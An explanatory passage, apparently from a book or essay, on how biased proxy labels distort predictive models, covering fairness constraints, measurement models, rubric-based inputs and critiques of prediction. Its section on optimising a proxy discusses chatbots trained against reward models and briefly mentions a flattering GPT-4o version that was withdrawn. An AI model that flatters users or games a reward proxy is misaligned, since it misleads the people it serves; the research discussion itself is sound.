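Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had the same difficulty with real data on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. They trained one model on age and past arrests, and another that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The data included re-arrests but not later crimes, so the researchers simulated the crimes under a range of assumptions. The smaller model predicted these crimes better when the researchers assumed that people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, and the larger model predicted them better when they assumed that those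 people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The choice of model therefore depends on the assumption, and the simulations provide no evidence about which assumption is right.

Their other case study used the artificial data set that accompanied the study of medical spending. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 features and one with 128 that left out past spending and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic conditions the following year. It also selected more Black patients. This is stronger evidence because the data included a measure of health, though recorded conditions are an imperfect one.

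The researchers suggest measuring Y* for a small group of people where possible. A few hundred cases may be too few to train a model but enough to choose between two sets of features. Where that isn't possible, they advise particular caution about features with no obvious connection to the risk, such as past spending in a model of illness.

### Fairness constraints on a biased label

Many methods for making models fairer impose a constraint during training, such as requiring the model to find the same share of positive cases in every group. The program checks this constraint against the labels, so a model can satisfy it and still be unfair when measured against Y*.

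The earlier example of two equally ill groups shows how. Each group has 200 ill people, and the records contain 160 of those in group A and 100 of those in group B. Suppose a model meets the constraint by finding 75% of the recorded cases in each group, but finds only 30% of the unrecorded cases, which look less like the ones it learned from. It then finds 132 ill people in group A (120 recorded and 12 unrecorded), or 66%, and 105 in group B (75 recorded and 30 unrecorded), or about 53%.

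A constraint can also direct help to the wrong group. Li and colleagues tested five ways of choosing which new cases to label, including adaptive sampling, which repeatedly checks which group the model serves worse and collects more examples from it. In the income data described earlier, the model wrongly appeared to serve men worse than women when measured against the recorded labels. A method that relied on those labels could therefore collect more examples from the group that needed them less.

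Their results for another measure, the share of high earners that a model finds in each group, were just as misleading. With a method that tries to reduce the gap between the sexes, the gap appeared to close after about 80 new labels. A team might have stopped there, although the gap measured against the simulated Y* had been growing. Comparing several models by their measured gaps could also lead a team to pick a less fair one.

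Demographic parity (equal rates of positive predictions) does not depend on the label, so it would share the screening places fairly between the two equally ill groups. But if one group really were sicker, parity would give its members too few places. The team needs some evidence about Y*, which it lacks, to know whether parity is appropriate.

### Optimising a proxy

The models discussed so far only rank people. Some systems also act to raise a score. For example, a chatbot in training learns to write answers that a reward model scores highly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when such a score leaves out some of what people value.

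"Consequences of Misaligned AI" models a world in which people care about several attributes, and the proxy includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The paper proves that if the system settles in a state that maximises the proxy, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

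The paper's example is a feed of online content with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best choice is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls.

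Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a second theorem about when such losses have no limit. Provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes total value below any chosen level if and only if a condition called compactness holds. Compactness means roughly that gains in some attributes can never make up for unlimited losses in another.

The philosopher Sven Neth argues that this condition does not capture the problem. In Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, people value happiness (x) and beauty (y) equally, neither can be negative, and resources are limited to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A system that maximises happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. The total falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the system started with 3 of each, but rises slightly from 4 if it started with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not guarantee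 harm. It also excludes every case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although optimising a proxy can do harm in those cases too.

Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Starting from 3 of each, beauty meets this condition because no state without beauty has a total above 4.25. When the condition holds, maximising the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than they are today. Actual Balance is easier to apply to a real decision than compactness, because it depends on whether any achievable amount of what the proxy measures would make up for losing something else entirely.

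Both analyses describe what happens in the long run when a system can move resources around. They fit a chatbot or a content feed better than they fit a hospital that ranks its patients once a year. Neth cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which training against a simplified reward model produced a similar rise and fall.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as the system runs, so that it always includes the attributes that currently matter most and least. They prove that this can reach the best outcome. Neth objects that people would need to measure every attribute and its importance, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth more modestly suggests stopping when things start getting worse, which is roughly what OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o. Stopping in time requires people to notice the decline, which is difficult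 when the harm is delayed or has other possible causes.

### Better labels and new measurements

The most direct repair is to train on something closer to Y*. In the medical spending case, changing only the label removed most of the measured gap in health. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reported a similar result using a statistic based on how easily a model can learn from each group's data. Among patients predicted to be at high risk, Black and White patients differed by 0.47 on this statistic when the label was total cost, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the label was active chronic conditions.

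Replacing the target with a better label works only if the files already contain one. Otherwise somebody has to collect it. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey asks people whether a doctor has ever diagnosed them with diabetes and also measures their blood sugar. The blood tests find people with undiagnosed diabetes, whom medical records would count as healthy. Researchers estimate that 29% of diabetics without health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance.

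Suppose 14% of insured people and 14% of uninsured people have diabetes. A model trained on diagnoses, with insurance status as an input, would estimate a risk of 11.8% for the insured and 9.9% for the uninsured. A clinic using it would be less likely to test the uninsured, whose diabetes doctors had missed more often. A model trained on blood test results would not have this fault.

New measurements cost money, but a modest number can be enough to estimate the bias, as with the judged samples described earlier. The sample should not depend on who already sees a doctor, because if a clinic offered blood tests only to its regular patients, the new label would miss some of the same people as the old one. For some quantities, such as unreported crime, no such test exists.

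### Measurement models

When a team knows something about how its labels go wrong, it can build that knowledge into a measurement model, which treats Y* as unknown and describes how Y* produces each label. If there are several labels, such as a person's arrests in two years, the model estimates the Y* that best fits all of them. Combining labels reduces the effect of unrelated errors, but an error that all the labels share can end up in the estimate of Y*.

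Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard tried this on the diabetes survey in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024). Their model gives each person an unobserved level of severity. People have diabetes if their severity is above zero, but they are diagnosed only if it passes a higher threshold, which is higher still for the uninsured. The researchers set the two diagnosis thresholds to match the published estimates of 16% and 29% undiagnosed, and assumed that nobody has a false diagnosis.

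The measurement model was trained on diagnoses alone and checked against the blood tests. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated diabetes risk for both insured and uninsured people, and including insurance status made the underestimate worse for the uninsured. The measurement model's predicted risks were close to the actual rates for both groups. Its overall accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 85.8% for the ordinary models and 86.1% for a model trained on the blood tests. The small difference in accuracy understates the improvement, since most people do not have diabetes and any reasonable model classifies them correctly.

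This success depended on testing people's blood first, because nobody could have estimated the 16% and 29% from diagnoses alone. One careful survey can then correct many models trained on ordinary records, as long as the rates of missed diagnosis are similar in the places that use those models.

Mikhaeil and colleagues also applied the method to the simulated arrests. It predicted behaviour better than both models in the table above, and almost as well as a model trained on the true behaviour. Someone who knows how policing affects arrests can therefore do better by keeping the neighbourhood in the model and correcting for that effect than by dropping the neighbourhood.

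But the researchers had given the method starting assumptions (priors) centred on the true strengths of the paths. The method can estimate only the total link between neighbourhood and arrests from arrest records. A total of 0.4 could be 0.4 + 0 or 0.24 + 0.16, so the split between policing and behaviour has to come from the priors, however many records there are. When Mikhaeil and colleagues deliberately assumed the wrong effect of neighbourhood on behaviour, the prediction errors again depended on where people lived. They accept that no one can check this assumption for real crime data.

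A measurement model at least requires the team to write down its assumption, which the team can then vary to see how much the predictions change. An ordinary model trained on arrests also assumes that the label equals the intended target (Y = Y*), but nobody has to state that assumption. But correcting a label that is biased by race or sex may require the model to use race or sex, which anti-discrimination law may forbid.

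### Rubric-based inputs

The theorem on extra features gives a reason to leave some out, but no way to choose which ones. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) propose starting from a rubric of criteria that experts consider relevant and giving the model nothing else. Goel also co-wrote the theorem.

They tested this on 1,112 applications to a large master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had given each application a score from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as Y*. To create a biased label, they raised men's scores and lowered women's by an average of up to 2.5 points, with some random variation. They then trained models on the biased scores and checked the models against the original scores.

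A common way to give a model an essay or a reference letter is to convert it into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises the text. The researchers did not tell the models each applicant's gender, but the embeddings revealed it almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996. They then changed names, pronouns and similar clues to make the same application look male or female. For a model that predicts the biased scores perfectly from the embeddings, they calculated that

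change in score = change in the unbiased model's score + 2b × 0.91

where b is the average number of points added for men and taken from women, and 0.91 is how much the altered clues changed the estimated probability that the applicant was a man. With b = 1, the label contains an unfair gap of 2 points, and the model passes on about 1.8 of them. At the largest advantage, hardly any women were among the top 20% of applicants.

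Removing the gendered words before making the embeddings reduced the AUC for gender only to 0.813, so the model could still pick up much of the bias. The rubric worked better. With help from the admissions staff, the researchers wrote 396 criteria on subjects such as coursework, grades and work experience, and used a language model to score every application on each one. This reduced the AUC for gender to 0.617, and changing the gender clues had almost no effect on the predictions.

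At every level of bias, the rubric model selected the group with the best original scores and the most even balance of men and women. Consistent with the theorem, models with embeddings were better at predicting the biased scores, but the rubric alone was best at predicting the original ones.

The researchers also tried averaging each applicant's predictions as a man and as a woman, but this did worse. Even when trained on the original scores, the embedding model favoured women by about 0.6 points, although men's and women's scores did not differ significantly after accounting for the rubric criteria. The researchers think the embeddings missed some relevant qualifications that women more often had, so the model used gender as a substitute. Averaging removed this advantage and penalised the women who had those qualifications. Isley and colleagues suggest that missing information of this kind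 could also explain why Amazon's hiring tool marked down the word "women's".

The test favoured the rubric in two ways. First, the officers whose scores served as Y* had also helped write the criteria, so the rubric was likely to contain what those scores reflected. If the officers overlook something that makes a good student, the rubric will probably omit it too. Second, the added bias depended only on gender, which the rubric left out. When Isley and colleagues instead gave extra points to graduates in economics, business and engineering, the quality of the selected group declined as the advantage grew, because those subjects were in the rubric. A rubric can therefore stop a model from reproducing a bias through irrelevant clues, but the model can still learn to give relevant criteria the wrong weight.

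### Whether to predict at all

Some critics think that these repairs miss a more basic problem. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, examine systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight consequential systems to study closely, and set out seven objections:

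- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The label may not match what people care about.
- The training data rarely match the setting where people use the model.
- Nobody can predict social outcomes very accurately.
- Technical changes cannot fully correct differences in performance between groups.
- Giving people a real chance to contest decisions uses up the promised savings.
- People change their behaviour to improve their scores.

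They found at least partial evidence for every objection in every one of the eight cases. They conclude that such a system is illegitimate by default, and that its developers should have to show how they have avoided these flaws. At present, they write, the burden falls on outsiders to prove harm. (The abstract of the 2024 journal version, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), puts the thesis differently, arguing that these systems fail on their own terms.)

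In a fictional example, a US state replaces its minimum driving age with a model of accident risk. Accidents are rare, so the developers use speeding violations as a proxy. Wealth and neighbourhood turn out to be strong predictors. Families move house to improve their children's scores, and teenagers who fail cannot find out why.

One reply is that the alternatives to predictive systems are flawed too. A minimum driving age of 16, for example, is a crude proxy for safe driving. Wang and colleagues discuss this case, drawing on work by Johnson and Zhang about how governments write eligibility rules. Officials often begin with a vague idea of who deserves help, choose categories that seem relevant, and never test whether the rules achieve their purpose. Interest groups may get their own categories added. Judges and caseworkers who use their discretion can be inconsistent and biased, and they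 don't have to state a goal.

Wang and colleagues answer that officials could test their rules, and that simple formulas people can work out by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning. This is a good argument against complicated models, but it doesn't help with a wrong target, since a simple formula fitted to medical spending would also underestimate the needs of people who get too little care. Their stronger point is that officials almost always need to know what their decision would change, as well as what is likely to happen. Advocates of prediction compare it to checking the forecast before taking an umbrella, where the only question is whether it will rain, but Wang and colleagues found no real policy problem that simple.

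Direct comparisons of the two approaches are limited. In the care management programme described earlier, filling the places strictly by predicted cost would have reached sicker patients than the hospital enrolled, though slightly fewer of them would have been Black. Practical matters also affected enrolment, so the difference cannot be attributed only to the choice between doctors and software.

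Liu and colleagues cite a 67% fall in pretrial detention in New Jersey after the state adopted an algorithmic risk assessment in 2017. They warn that such tools often arrive alongside other reforms, which makes the tools' separate effect hard to establish. In a large pilot scheme for unemployed people, randomly selected caseworkers could see a program's recommendations but mostly ignored them.

Many comparisons of people and models also evaluate both against the model's proxy target. If a model predicts re-arrest more accurately than a judge does, that may be partly because the judge was trying to assess something else, such as the danger of a serious crime. The model would score higher even where the judge had the better target. A fair comparison needs an outcome that neither the model nor the judge has shaped, or a trial that measures what happens to people under each system.

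Wang and colleagues are right that developers should have to produce this evidence, since they chose the target and are asking others to rely on it. But a model's flaws do not by themselves justify keeping the current practice. A housing office that rejects a predictive score still has to rank its applicants, and its existing priority categories may never have been tested.
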